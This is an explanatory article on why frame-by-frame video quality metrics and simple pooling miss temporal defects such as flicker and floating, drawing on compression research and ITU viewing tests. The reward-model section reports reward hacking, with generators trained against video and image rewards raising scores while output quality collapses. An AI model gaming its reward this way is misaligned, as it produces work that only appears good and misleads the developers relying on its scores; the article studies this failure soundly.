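# Why per-frame judgments miss defects in video and other outputs that unfold over time

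## Frame scores, pooling and reward models: the basic notions

Video quality assessment measures how good a video looks to the people who watch it. A common shortcut is to score each frame, or still picture, as if it were a photograph and then average the scores. This takes little computation and works reasonably well for blur, noise and other faults within a frame. It works poorly for faults in the relation between frames, such as flicker or events in the wrong order. AI developers now use the same shortcut on generated videos, long texts and the work of AI agents. They score the output piece by piece, combine the scores, and use the result to train the system that produced it.

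A ten-second street shot from a fixed camera, compressed for streaming, can look clean wherever it is paused, yet the whole picture pulses faintly about twice a second when it plays. The pulse comes from the encoder, which saves space by storing most frames as predictions from earlier frames. At intervals, it codes a frame entirely on its own, called an I-frame. *Characterizing Perceptual Artifacts in Compressed Video Streams* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2014) explains that each new I-frame is coded independently of the predicted frame just before it, so the brightness can jump between the two, sometimes across the entire picture. The pulse repeats at the same interval as the I-frames. Faults of this kind are called temporal defects. They lie in the relation between frames and may not be visible in any single frame.

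The frame rate, the number of frames shown per second, matters because the eye blends frames that follow each other quickly enough. *The VIP Gallery for Video Processing Education* (2020), a set of teaching demonstrations, includes a video that cycles between black and white at 60 hertz. Viewers see a steady grey screen, although every frame is pure black or pure white. So viewers can see something in a video that none of its frames contains, and presumably that can include defects.

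### Ratings by viewers and scores by metrics

Viewers' ratings are the standard for video quality. *The Evolution of Video Quality Measurement* (Winkler and Mohandas, 2008) describes a typical test, in which 15 to 30 people rate a set of clips and each clip's average rating is its mean opinion score (MOS). That average is noisy. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard for viewing tests, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), asks for at least 15 observers in a formal test and a 95% confidence interval around every mean. If 15 viewers rate a clip on a five-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval extends about 0.4 points to either side of the mean. A faint pulse that lowered the clip's score by 0.2 points would fall within that margin of error.

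Panels are slow and expensive, so engineers write metrics, which are algorithms meant to predict the MOS. People sometimes call the prediction a MOS too, and ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* exists partly to distinguish viewers' ratings from models' estimates. A full-reference metric compares the video frame by frame with an undamaged original, and the two must be exactly aligned. A no-reference metric uses only the video itself. It can be used more widely, but it has to distinguish damage from content, and Winkler and Mohandas point out that such a metric might mistake a chessboard for compression blocks. Reduced-reference metrics compare a few features of the video and the original, such as the amount of motion. A video that an AI model generates from a text prompt has no original, so a full-reference comparison is impossible.

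To judge a metric, researchers compare its ranking of many clips with the viewers' ranking. The usual figure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ clips without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of clip $i$. It is 1 when the orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With four clips, a metric that swaps the best two and gets the others right scores 0.8. The figure depends only on order, so a metric can use any scale it likes.

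A high rank correlation is evidence mainly about the clips in the test. If those clips differ mostly in sharpness, a metric that ignores time can rank them well. Zeng and colleagues report what looks like an example. Several well-known metrics predicted the quality of paused frames reasonably well, but did much worse at predicting how much better a newer compression standard looked than its predecessor. They attribute the drop largely to flicker and other temporal artifacts that the metrics failed to assess.

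### PSNR

The oldest metric still in everyday use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It is a full-reference measure, and its only ingredient is the mean squared error (MSE): subtract each pixel of the original from the matching pixel of the processed video, square the difference, and average. For pixel values that run from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

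measured in decibels (dB), with higher values for smaller errors. If every pixel is off by 5 levels, the MSE is 25 and the PSNR about 34.2 dB. If every pixel is off by 10, it falls to about 28.1 dB.

The definition of PSNR doesn't specify how to combine frames into one score for a whole video. NTIA's *Reference Algorithm for Computing Peak Signal to Noise Ratio (PSNR)* (2009), a proposal from the US telecommunications agency, averages the squared error over the entire clip and takes the logarithm once. *AudioLift* (2026), a paper on animated avatars, computes a PSNR for every frame and averages the decibels. For a clip of two frames, one off by 5 levels and the other by 10, the first method gives 30.2 dB and the second 31.1 dB. The gap can be much wider. A frame with no error has an infinite PSNR, so a single such frame makes the average infinite. *TVRN* (2026), a paper on reducing and restoring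 a video's frame rate, avoids averaging decibels for this reason.

PSNR has obvious limits even for still images. Winkler and Mohandas show two versions of a picture with identical PSNR. In one, the noise is hard to see among rocks and sea, while in the other it stands out against a smooth sky. But PSNR has been hard to beat. The Video Quality Experts Group, made up of laboratories and companies that test metrics together, compared nine models with over 26,000 ratings by viewers. According to its *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000), PSNR was statistically on a par with most of them. The group suspected that its careful alignment of the videos had helped PSNR, and it concluded that none of the models could replace a panel of viewers.

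PSNR can give a flickering video the same score as one whose brightness changes only once. For example, a ten-second video of a motionless scene, shot at 30 frames per second, might have two damaged copies. In copy A, the first half is uniformly 5 levels too bright and the second half 5 levels too dark. In copy B, the error switches between too bright and too dark every three frames, so the video flickers throughout. The two copies contain the same frames in a different order. Every frame has an MSE of 25, so both copies get 34.2 dB by either way of averaging.

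### One scheme and two ways it can fail

Most frame-based metrics fit one formula. Write the frames of a video as $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Then

$$S = P\big(q(x_1), \dots, q(x_T)\big).$$

Here $q$ computes a frame score from one frame alone, and $P$ combines the $T$ frame scores into a single score $S$ for the video. This combining step is called temporal pooling. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2020) set the problem up this way in *A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment* and note that the plain average is the most widely used choice of $P$. Evaluators of generated video use it too. *VBench* (2023), a set of tests for video generators, measures aesthetic quality by running a still-image predictor on every frame and averaging the results. It has a separate flicker test that compares neighbouring frames.

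A temporal defect can get lost at either stage of the formula, and it matters a great deal which.

The score $q$ may miss the defect entirely. In copies A and B, for example, every frame scores 34.2 dB, so $P$ receives the same number 300 times for both and must give them the same result, whatever pooling rule it uses. The remedy is to compute $q$ on a pair of frames, $q(x_t, x_{t+1})$, or a longer stretch, instead of a single frame.

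$P$ can also hide a defect that $q$ registers. Suppose a clip of 300 frames scores 0.9 on every frame except nine, where the picture breaks up and the score drops to 0.1. The average is 0.876. A clip that is slightly soft throughout and scores 0.87 on every frame ranks below it, although many viewers would presumably mind a third of a second of broken picture more than a little softness. The frame scores are fine here, and a different $P$, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst moments, would make the defect count for more in the clip's score.

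Averaging also ignores order, so shuffling the frames does not change the result. An order-sensitive $P$ can detect that frame scores swing up and down, but only if they do swing. Plotting the frame scores before pooling them therefore shows which part of a metric needs work. If the scores change where viewers see the fault, it is $P$; if they stay flat, it is $q$.

One visible fault can involve both problems. *Feedback Recurrent Autoencoder for Video Compression* (2020) describes a neural-network encoder whose output flickered slightly at I-frames, as in the street clip. One cause was that quality fell from frame to frame after each I-frame and jumped back up at the next. Frame scores record this pattern, but the training objective averaged over frames, so it did nothing to favour even quality. The other cause was a slight shift of colour in flat regions. MS-SSIM, the picture-similarity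 measure in use, appears to be partly insensitive to such shifts, so the frame scores recorded little of this. A better pooling rule could have addressed the uneven quality, but could not have done much about the colour shift.

Mantel, Ladret and Kunlin (2011), in *Measurement of compression-induced temporal artifacts in subjective and objective video quality assessment*, found a similar split in an experiment with viewers. They chose videos whose compression mainly caused temporal artifacts and repaired them with two versions of a filter, one that worked only within frames and one that also worked across them. Viewers compared the results in pairs, and their choices showed that part of perceived quality is purely temporal. PSNR and SSIM, another picture-similarity measure, rated both repaired versions above the unrepaired video but did not distinguish between them. Two metrics designed for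 video, VQM and MOVIE, did not account for the defect either. In some cases they failed to detect it, and in others their temporal component responded but the spatial components outweighed it. That second failure comes from combining different kinds of measurement rather than from pooling over time, but the remedy is similarly to change how the scores are combined.

### Reward models

So far the score has only been a measurement. A reward model is a model whose scores developers act on, either to select the best of several outputs or to train a generator to produce outputs that score higher. For qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, developers usually fit one to human choices. They show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and look for a function $r$ that gives the preferred output the higher number. The standard link between numbers and choices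 is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) writes out for images. The probability that people prefer output $a$ to output $b$ is

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean even odds, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$ over all the recorded pairs. A pair that $r$ ranks correctly by a wide margin costs almost nothing, and a pair that it ranks confidently the wrong way round costs a lot.

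This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute amount of quality. The model also simplifies how people choose. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that it assumes a preference depends on the quality of each item separately, with no interaction between the two. In its basic form, the model also does not allow for ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that the standard loss often puts a sizeable gap between the rewards of two videos that people judged equal, and uses an extended version with ties as a third possible outcome.

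A preference label records which clip won but not why. If the winners in the training data mostly had both sharper frames and steadier motion, a reward model can fit the labels from sharpness alone, even though the raters watched whole clips at full speed. To learn about flicker, the model needs an input that covers several frames and enough pairs in which flicker decided the rater's choice.

Blind spots matter more when a generator is trained against the reward. A metric that misses a defect will misrank some clips, and someone may notice. But when that metric is the training reward, nothing discourages the defect, and if the defect slightly raises the score on something the reward does measure, training encourages it. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) gives an example of a missing penalty in a video compressor. The compressor's training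 objective judged each frame independently and did not penalise inconsistency over time, and some regions of the output were plausible in every frame but unstable from one to the next. The proposed fix adds a term that compares the change between consecutive output frames with the change in the original video, so that real movement isn't penalised.

*CoRe* (2026) trained a reward model for video on preference pairs, froze it, and then optimised a generator against it. Over 1,000 steps the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of how much the videos moved fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and a measure of image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones, 0.753 against 0.554. That run included a second training objective to limit how far the generator drifted. Without it, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had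 collapsed by step 100, while the reward climbed rapidly. This is usually called reward hacking, and it also happens with image generators. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found them reaching high scores with unrealistic, artifact-ridden pictures under a wide range of rewards.

The $x_t$ in the formula for $S$ can also be the sentences of an essay or the steps of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software. Every sentence in an essay can be fluent and plausible while the ninth contradicts the second. Similarly, each of an agent's steps can look sensible by itself even though the agent deletes a file before backing it up.

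## Defects that no single frame contains

As copies A and B showed, frame scores can miss flicker completely, whatever rule combines them. The general argument has three premises:

1. The frame score $q(x_t)$ depends only on frame $x_t$. A full-reference metric also uses the matching frame of the original, but no other frame.
2. The video's score $S$ depends only on the list of frame scores $q(x_1), \dots, q(x_T)$.
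3. Some pairs of videos have identical lists of frame scores, yet viewers see a defect in one and not in the other.

Therefore, $S$ is the same for both videos in such a pair. The first two premises just describe how a frame-based metric works, so whether the argument holds depends on the third.

A grey wall gives a cleaner pair than copies A and B, because one version of it has no change of brightness at all. A fixed camera films the wall, and one patch has a true pixel value of 120. In one compressed version the patch is 122 in every frame. In the other it alternates between 118 and 122. Both versions are off by 2 levels in every frame, so the squared error is always 4 and the PSNR is always

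$$10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{4} \approx 42.1 \text{ dB}.$$

The steady version deserves that high score, because its wall is only slightly too bright and nobody would notice without the original next to it. The alternating version flickers, at 15 cycles per second if the video runs at 30 frames per second. On a screen with a typical gamma of 2.2, the step from 118 to 122 raises the emitted light by almost 8%, which should be easy to see on a large patch.

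A little algebra shows where the information goes. Let $e_t$ be the error in frame $t$, meaning the compressed value minus the true one. Flicker comes from changes in this error, and

$$(e_{t+1} - e_t)^2 = e_t^2 + e_{t+1}^2 - 2e_t e_{t+1}.$$

The first two terms on the right are the squared errors of the two frames, and PSNR uses only these. The last term depends on whether the two errors have the same sign, which squaring each error separately discards. The sum is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0 for the steady patch and 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 for the alternating patch.

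The same problem affects any $q$ that reduces a frame to one number, not just squared error, because many different frames get the same number. A 32-bit score has about 4 billion possible values, while a patch of eight grey pixels has about 18 billion billion possible states. Alternating two frames that have the same score but visibly different brightness produces flicker that $q$ can't detect.

### What a better pooling rule can do

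Like the average, the median, the minimum and any percentile stay the same when the frame scores are reordered. So does the standard deviation, even though it measures how much the scores vary. Suppose half the frames of a 300-frame clip score 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.2 whether the quality drops once in the middle or flickers between the two levels at every frame. A rule that subtracts a penalty based on the standard deviation would therefore penalise both cases equally.

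A rule that depends on frame order can distinguish these two clips. The absolute differences between neighbouring scores add up to 0.4 for the clip with one drop and 119.6 for the clip that switches at every frame. But the sum is zero for both versions of the grey wall, because every frame in them scores 42.1 dB.

Streaming is a real case where the order of the frame scores matters, because services switch between versions of a video as the connection speed changes. Ni, Eg and colleagues (2011), in *Flicker Effects in Adaptive Video Streaming to Handheld Devices*, showed 28 people 12-second clips on iPhones. Some clips switched between high and low picture quality at regular periods of 6 to 180 frames, and others stayed at one level. When the quality switched faster than about once a second, viewers found the clip more annoying than constant low quality, although about half of its frames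 were better. With periods above two seconds, they mostly preferred the switching clip.

An average of frame scores would put every switching clip above the constant low-quality one, and would give the fast and slow versions about the same score. Here the frame scores do reflect the defect, and a different $P$ could account for it. Viewers' answers to a second question suggest that they were reacting to the switching itself. They called the quality stable in 95% of responses to constant high quality and 71% of responses to constant low quality, but in only 31% of responses to clips with a 6-frame period. The 31% covers all the quality differences tested, and when the two levels were very close, viewers called the clip stable in about two thirds of responses.

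Detecting the flicker in the grey wall requires dropping one of the first two premises. Dropping the first means computing $q$ on two or more frames together, as the measures in "Measures that compare frames with one another" do. Dropping the second means giving $P$ more than quality scores, for example the average brightness of each region in each frame. A later stage could easily detect the flicker from the list 118, 122, 118, 122, even though each number came from a single frame. So a metric can process a video one frame at a time and still detect temporal defects, provided it doesn't reduce each frame to a quality score before comparing the frames.

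### Kinds of temporal defect

Pausing a video is a quick way to tell temporal defects from spatial ones, and Zeng and colleagues classify compression artifacts this way. Blur, visible block edges, colour bleeding and ringing (faint ripples beside a sharp edge) are spatial defects, visible in a paused frame. Flicker, floating and jerkiness are temporal and appear during playback. The table follows this classification and adds freezing.

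| Defect | What viewers see in playback | Usual cause | What a paused frame shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse flicker, or pulsing | The brightness of a large area jumps at intervals | A new I-frame that doesn't match the frame before it | Usually nothing |
| Fine flicker | Blocks in slow-moving areas flash from frame to frame | Rounding errors that differ between frames | Blockiness |
| Mosquito noise | Specks buzz around the edges of moving objects | Ringing and prediction errors that change as the object moves | Ripples beside edges |
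| Texture floating | Water or foliage seems to slide over the scene | The encoder copies texture unchanged while the camera moves | Little or nothing |
| Edge floating | A strip of still background moves along with a passing object | The encoder copies blocks next to the object's outline | Little or nothing |
| Jerkiness | Objects move in jumps | Too few frames per second for the speed of the movement | Nothing |
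| Freezing | The picture stops, then continues or skips ahead | Data that arrives late or not at all | Nothing |

Zeng and colleagues treat mosquito noise as a kind of flicker. They split flicker into three kinds because earlier descriptions disagreed about whether it appeared in large background areas or near the outlines of objects. They leave out freezing because it comes from transmission rather than compression. Freezing is easy to confuse with jerkiness, in which new frames keep arriving but too seldom for movement to look continuous. When a video freezes, no new picture appears for a while.

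Texture floating results from minimising the error of each frame. When the camera pans slowly across a lake, the encoder has to shift the water's texture a little in every frame and correct the details to code it accurately. It can save bits by using "skip mode", which copies a block from the previous frame without any correction. One patch of rippled water looks much like the next, so the copy adds little to the mean squared error. But the water then stays in place on the screen while the rest of the scene moves, so viewers see it drift over the scene at the speed of the pan. Zeng and colleagues found this very noticeable and annoying, and in 2014 they knew of no metric that assessed it reliably.

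The difference between the two classes also affects how researchers collect labels. In *PEA265*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a large set of labelled artifacts by asking 30 people to watch compressed clips and circle the defects. The viewers worked in six groups of five, and each group looked for one type of artifact. A labelled example of blur, blocking, ringing or colour bleeding is a square of 72 by 72 pixels from one frame. An example of flicker or floating is a square of the same size over ten consecutive frames, because these defects are visible only when the frames play.

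### How I-frames make a picture pulse

The earlier street clip pulsed because the encoder coded each I-frame independently of the frame before it. Both frames show nearly the same scene and are close to the original, so independent coding alone doesn't explain the jump between them. The jump also depends on how the encoder rounds.

An H.264 encoder first predicts each block of pixels. Then it subtracts the prediction from the original, rounds the remainder coarsely to save bits, and stores the result. The decoder makes the same prediction and adds the rounded remainder. For a single value, with original $o_t$, prediction $p_t$ and decoded result $r_t$,

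$$r_t = p_t + \text{round}(o_t - p_t).$$

This simplifies the formula that Kuszpet, Kletsel and colleagues (2007) give in *Post-Processing for Flicker Reduction in H.264/AVC*. The full version converts the remainder into spatial frequencies before rounding and converts it back afterwards. They point out that two nearly equal originals can produce different decoded pictures if the predictions differ.

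The encoder predicts an I-frame from pixels already coded in the same frame instead of from an earlier frame. The grey wall's values come from a made-up example in which the original is 120 throughout, the encoder rounds remainders to multiples of 8, and there is an I-frame every 15 frames.

| Frames | Source of the prediction | Prediction | Remainder | Rounded | Decoded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
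| First I-frame | Nearby pixels | 114 | 6 | 8 | 122 |
| Next 14 frames | Previous frame | 122 | −2 | 0 | 122 |
| Second I-frame | Nearby pixels | 110 | 10 | 8 | 118 |
| Next 14 frames | Previous frame | 118 | 2 | 0 | 118 |

In the 14 frames after the first I-frame, the remainder rounds to zero, so the encoder repeats 122. The second I-frame's prediction leads to a different rounding error. Each of the 30 frames is off by exactly 2 levels, and the only visible change is the jump of 4 levels between frames 15 and 16. Rounding to multiples of 8 keeps every error within 4 levels, but errors in consecutive frames can have opposite signs and produce a jump of up to 8 levels.

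The example assumes that the prediction from nearby pixels changes from 114 to 110 between the two I-frames. In a perfectly still scene without camera noise, the prediction might not change, and both I-frames would come out the same. In real footage, noise and small movements alter the neighbouring pixels, and the encoder may also switch to a different prediction method. Earlier researchers attributed most of the flicker to those switches. Kuszpet and colleagues found that explanation insufficient, because flicker remained when they made the encoder use the same prediction method throughout.

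Pulsing is worst at low and medium bitrates, where the rounding is coarse, and in static areas, where long runs of copied frames make the interruption easy to see. Zeng and colleagues note that placing I-frames only at scene changes removes most of the pulsing. This is presumably because the picture changes completely then anyway. But without regular I-frames, viewers can start or resume playback at fewer points, and transmission errors spread further.

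Kuszpet and colleagues reduce the pulse after decoding. Their filter blends the I-frame, and if necessary several frames after it, with a prediction from the preceding frame. This lowered a measure of flicker by almost 30% in the best cases. It also lowered PSNR, which is computed frame by frame, by up to about 0.5 dB, so the filtered video scored slightly worse even though it flickered less.

### Evidence from viewers

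Jiménez-Moreno, Martínez-Enríquez and colleagues (2014), in *Standard-Compliant Low-Pass Temporal Filter to Reduce the Perceived Flicker Artifact*, tested whether viewers notice an improvement when a filter reduces flicker but lowers PSNR. The filter works inside the encoder and blends blocks of each I-frame with matching blocks of the previous frame. A setting limits how much PSNR the filtered blocks may lose. Ten people watched 24 clips, each first in an ordinary H.264 version and then in a processed one, and said whether they noticed an improvement. When the setting allowed a loss of 0.5 dB, they did in 40% of comparisons in one half of the test and 32% in the other. When it allowed 2 dB, the figures rose to 58% and 56%, so viewers saw an improvement in more than half of the comparisons despite the lower PSNR.

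The test was small, and its design could have inflated all the percentages. The ordinary version always came first, and viewers only had to say whether the second was better, which may have encouraged them to say yes. This bias is less likely to explain the difference between the 0.5 dB and 2 dB versions, because viewers saw both under the same conditions and in random order.

The experiment by Mantel and colleagues, in which PSNR and SSIM failed to distinguish two repaired versions of a video, tests the third premise more directly. The defect was mosquito noise, and the control was a filter that worked only within frames. It improved the single frames, but any noise it left could still change from one frame to the next. If a video's quality depended only on the quality of its frames, viewers would have had little reason to judge the two repairs differently. But the researchers chose clips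 with mainly temporal artifacts, so the experiment doesn't show how much temporal quality matters in ordinary video.

How visible a given flicker is also depends on movement. In *On the Visibility of Flicker Distortions in Naturalistic Videos*, Choi, Cormack and Bovik (2013) tested whether motion silencing, an illusion in which changes to an object seem to stop when it moves fast enough, also occurs in real footage. They used six scenes, including a baseball batter, a BMX rider and a tractor, and made ten-second clips that alternated between two levels of H.264 compression. One level was always excellent and the other was good, poor or bad, and the clips went through 3, 5 or 7.5 cycles per second. There were 36 clips, including one steady version of each scene. The flicker covered the whole frame, according to their *LIVE Flicker Video Database* (2015), which holds the clips and ratings.

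Forty-three students followed a chosen moving object with their eyes, which an eye tracker confirmed, and moved a mouse up or down to rate how visible the flicker on it was, from 0 to 100. The researchers shifted each student's ratings to correct for their measured reaction time, between about 0.5 and 1.2 seconds, and subtracted the student's rating of the steady version. Then they correlated the average rating with the object's speed over the course of each clip.

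Flicker was generally less visible when the object moved faster. When the quality alternated between excellent and poor five times a second, the correlation between speed and flicker visibility was −0.92 for the batter and −0.91 for a red car. For the BMX rider it was only −0.45, probably because his speed changed faster than people could move the mouse. Within his four sweeps it ranged from −0.66 to −0.97. The tractor was an exception, with a correlation of −0.74 at the same setting but +0.56 when the quality alternated between excellent and bad. Choi and colleagues suggest that the tractor's slow movement and gradual changes in speed, along with the camera's panning and zooming, may have weakened or distorted the effect.

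In these clips the frame scores do swing up and down, so an order-sensitive $P$ could detect the alternation. It still couldn't measure how visible the alternation was, because visibility depends on speed, which is a relation between frames. Two clips could have the same swings in their frame scores even though viewers barely noticed the flicker in one and found it obvious in the other.

Speed alone may not explain the correlations, because each comes from one short clip in which other things changed too. For example, fast objects blur, and blur may make the difference between good and bad compression harder to see. Whatever the cause, flicker is not equally visible in the fast and slow moments, so a metric that assigns a fixed penalty to each swing in quality will get some of them wrong.

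### When temporal defects leave traces in single frames

Some temporal defects leave marks in single frames, so a good enough frame score could catch them indirectly. A paused frame from a video with mosquito noise has ripples beside its edges, and one from a video with fine flicker usually has visible blocks. In a generated video, a hand that melts into a cup halfway through a gesture also looks wrong in the paused frame, and some detectors of distorted bodies and objects work on single frames.

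But a trace is useful to a frame score only if it grows and shrinks with the temporal defect, and ripples do this imperfectly. Viewers see a slightly dirty outline if the ripples keep their shape and move with the edge, but a buzzing swarm if they change shape in every frame. A paused frame may look the same in both cases, so a frame score based on the ripples could indicate that mosquito noise is possible, but not measure how bad it is.

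Smearing in a single frame can be a misleading sign of a video's quality. A filter that blends neighbouring frames to suppress flicker also blurs anything that differs between them. Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues show this on a clip of a television presenter. With a weight of 0.8 on the current frame and 0.2 on the previous one, the PSNR of one I-frame was 38.14 dB. With equal weights it was 37.46 dB, and some detail had disappeared from her face and suit. The blur is a real fault, and a frame score should reflect it. But the same score reflects little or none of the flicker that the filter removed, so a developer who tuned the filter by frame scores alone would turn it off.

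Jerkiness and freezing may leave no trace in any single frame. If a player drops every second frame and shows each remaining one twice, every picture on the screen is still a clean frame from the source, so a no-reference frame score cannot detect the problem. A full-reference score can, because it compares each repeated frame with a different frame of the original, and the mismatch grows with the movement in the scene. However, the mismatch also depends on how much of the picture moves and how much contrast it has, so it does not directly measure how jerky the video looks. A generated video has no original, so this comparison is not possible. Single frames also cannot show that events are in the wrong order. A cup that is whole in one frame and broken in another looks fine in both, whichever comes first.

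Spatial and temporal damage often occur together, because coarser compression usually makes both worse. A frame score can then rank clips well without measuring anything temporal. In *Evaluating the Effect of Compression on Video Temporal Consistency*, Zsoldos (2026) studied when this correlation fails. He compressed 44 sequences with H.264, HEVC, VP9 and AV1, at seven bitrates from 1 to 8 megabits per second. He compared VMAF, a widely used quality metric that relies heavily on spatial features, with the MOVIE index, which follows distortions along the paths of moving objects. He sorted the sequences into four groups by how much consecutive frames differed. In three of the groups, higher VMAF scores tended to go with less temporal distortion. The exception was the third group from the bottom, which he describes as irregular motion such as crowds and water. Some clips in that group scored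 above 90 on VMAF but had the worst MOVIE values in the dataset.

Zsoldos argues that irregular motion makes the encoder's predictions fail, so it inserts more I-frames, which are sharp individually but don't fit together. His figures give this little support. I-frames made up 0.57% of frames in the irregular group, against 0.61% in a calmer group that showed no such anomaly and 0.50% in the group with the most motion. His grouping is also rough, because it relies on the size of the difference between frames, which doesn't measure how predictable the motion is. He also compares two metrics, one of which, MOVIE, had failed to account for the mosquito noise in Mantel and colleagues' experiment. His planned study with viewers could show whether the clips that score so well on VMAF look unstable.

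## How people rate a video whose quality changes: the ITU tests and the effects of memory

Researchers check metrics against viewers' ratings, which depend on how long the clip is, when viewers rate it and what they still remember by then. The ITU first issued BT.500, its standard for viewing tests, in 1974 and has revised it 15 times, most recently in 2023. In the standard's older methods, viewers give a short clip a single grade. The ITU later added methods in which viewers rate continuously, because digital compression made picture quality change from one moment to the next.

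### Five grades and ten-second clips

BT.500 has two five-grade scales, one for how good the picture looks and one for how much a fault disturbs the viewer.

| Grade | Quality | Impairment |
|---:|---|---|
| 5 | Excellent | Imperceptible |
| 4 | Good | Perceptible, but not annoying |
| 3 | Fair | Slightly annoying |
| 2 | Poor | Annoying |
| 1 | Bad | Very annoying |

The double-stimulus impairment scale method (DSIS) uses the right-hand scale. Viewers watch the undamaged clip for about 10 seconds, a grey screen for 3 seconds, and then the processed version for about another 10. They know which version is which, and they grade the damage when the screen turns grey again. The ITU suggests showing the pair twice if the impairments are very small or the pictures move.

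In the double-stimulus continuous quality-scale method (DSCQS), viewers watch an original clip and a processed version at least twice, in random order, without knowing which is which. They mark the quality of each on a vertical line labelled from excellent to bad. Researchers convert the marks to numbers from 0 to 100 and subtract the processed clip's score from the original's. If a viewer puts the original at 80 and the processed clip at 65, the result is 15. Pinson and Wolf (2003), in *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, point out that viewers sometimes enter the two marks the wrong way round. For one clip, most viewers' differences lay around 77, but one viewer's was −75.

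ITU also warns against reading most results as absolute measures of quality, because viewers adjust their grades to the range of clips in the test. Pinson and Wolf saw this effect when a clip from a VHS tape came up near the start of a session. Until then, the viewers had seen studio-quality video only in a training session, and several rated the clip as perfect. Another group saw the same clip later in the session, and their ratings agreed better with those from an earlier experiment.

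According to ITU, experience suggests that showing a clip for longer than 10 seconds doesn't help people grade it. When the available footage is shorter, ITU allows testers to join segments and reverse every other one, so that the picture doesn't jump at the joins. They have to reverse the original footage and run it through the system again, because playing the processed clip backwards could show changes in quality that the real system would never produce. For example, if quality declines after each I-frame, it would improve towards each I-frame in the backwards clip.

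Some researchers recommend even shorter clips. Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, had 24 people rate four scenes at five levels of distortion, in clips of 1.5 to 10 seconds. Ratings of 1.5-second clips were significantly less accurate than ratings of clips of 5 seconds or more. Accuracy rose steadily with clip length up to about 7 seconds, but the researchers considered anything from 5 to 10 seconds satisfactory. They recommend 5 seconds for DSCQS, because a simple trial with two clips and 5 seconds for voting would then take 15 seconds instead of 25. However, they deliberately chose scenes that stay much the same throughout, so their result provides little evidence about faults that come and go.

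### Why digital video needed longer tests

In digital video, the amount of damage depends on the scene. *Recency effect in the subjective assessment of digitally-coded television pictures* (Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues, 1995) explains this for MPEG-2, the compression standard of early digital television. At a constant bitrate, scenes with a lot of movement produce more data than the encoder's buffer can hold, and the picture gets worse until the movement subsides. The quality of one 10-second stretch of a programme can then be very different from that of the next. The ITU gives this variation as its reason for adding longer tests. It found that 10 seconds was too short for viewers to judge what could happen in a real service, and that it was very difficult to choose a representative clip or even to tell how representative a clip was.

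Rare faults are an even bigger problem. ITU notes that errors in transmission can cause visible glitches so seldom that none would be expected in a 10-second clip, and it calls the usual timing "clearly not suitable" for such tests. Suppose a glitch occurs at random about once a minute. The chance that a clip of $L$ seconds contains at least one is

$$1 - e^{-L/60},$$

which is 15% for a 10-second clip, 8% for a 5-second clip and over 99% for five minutes. Picking a 10-second clip because it contains a glitch leads to the opposite error, since it makes the fault look about six times as frequent as it is. ITU accordingly asks testers who edit such recordings into short clips to make sure that they are typical of a longer stretch.

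ITU also advises testers to use moving material. It accepts still images as a valid test for encoders that compress each picture separately, but it still recommends moving sequences, which make coding noise easier to see and are closer to real television. For encoders that exploit the similarity between frames, it says every test scene should contain movement. A detailed still image may be hard for the first type of encoder and easy for the second, which can copy most of it from frame to frame. The most demanding scenes on ITU's list have detail and complex movement in every part of the screen, such as a scene with a patterned curtain blowing in the wind behind the action.

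Difficult test scenes reveal faults but not how often viewers at home would see them. The ITU describes a way to estimate this. Testers first compute how hard each test clip is to compress and have viewers rate the compressed versions, which shows how quality falls as difficulty rises. Then they measure the difficulty of ordinary broadcasts over a long period, which in the ITU's example is 130 hours from one week. From these two results, they calculate the share of broadcast time in which quality drops by a given amount. This share doesn't show whether the bad moments come all at once or are spread over the week, which may well matter to viewers.

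### Rating with a slider

In the ITU's single-stimulus continuous quality evaluation (SSCQE), viewers watch a long programme once, without the original for comparison, and move a slider as the quality changes. The slider travels 10 centimetres and has no spring, so it stays where the viewer leaves it. A computer records its position twice a second. Each segment shows one type of programme, such as sport or news, at one setting, such as a particular bitrate, and lasts at least 5 minutes. A session lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the panel has at least 15 non-experts. Each viewer therefore produces at least 600 readings per segment, whereas DSIS produces one grade for each 10-second clip.

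Each slider reading rates a short stretch of moving video rather than a single frame, so a defect such as the flickering grey wall could lower it. If the defect doesn't show in the final score, the cause may be the way the readings were combined.

Testers average the readings across viewers to get a curve of quality over time. The ITU suggests that they can also turn the curve into a histogram, which shows how much of the programme was at each level of quality. The histogram leaves out the order of the readings, so a programme with one bad minute can have the same histogram as one with sixty separate bad seconds.

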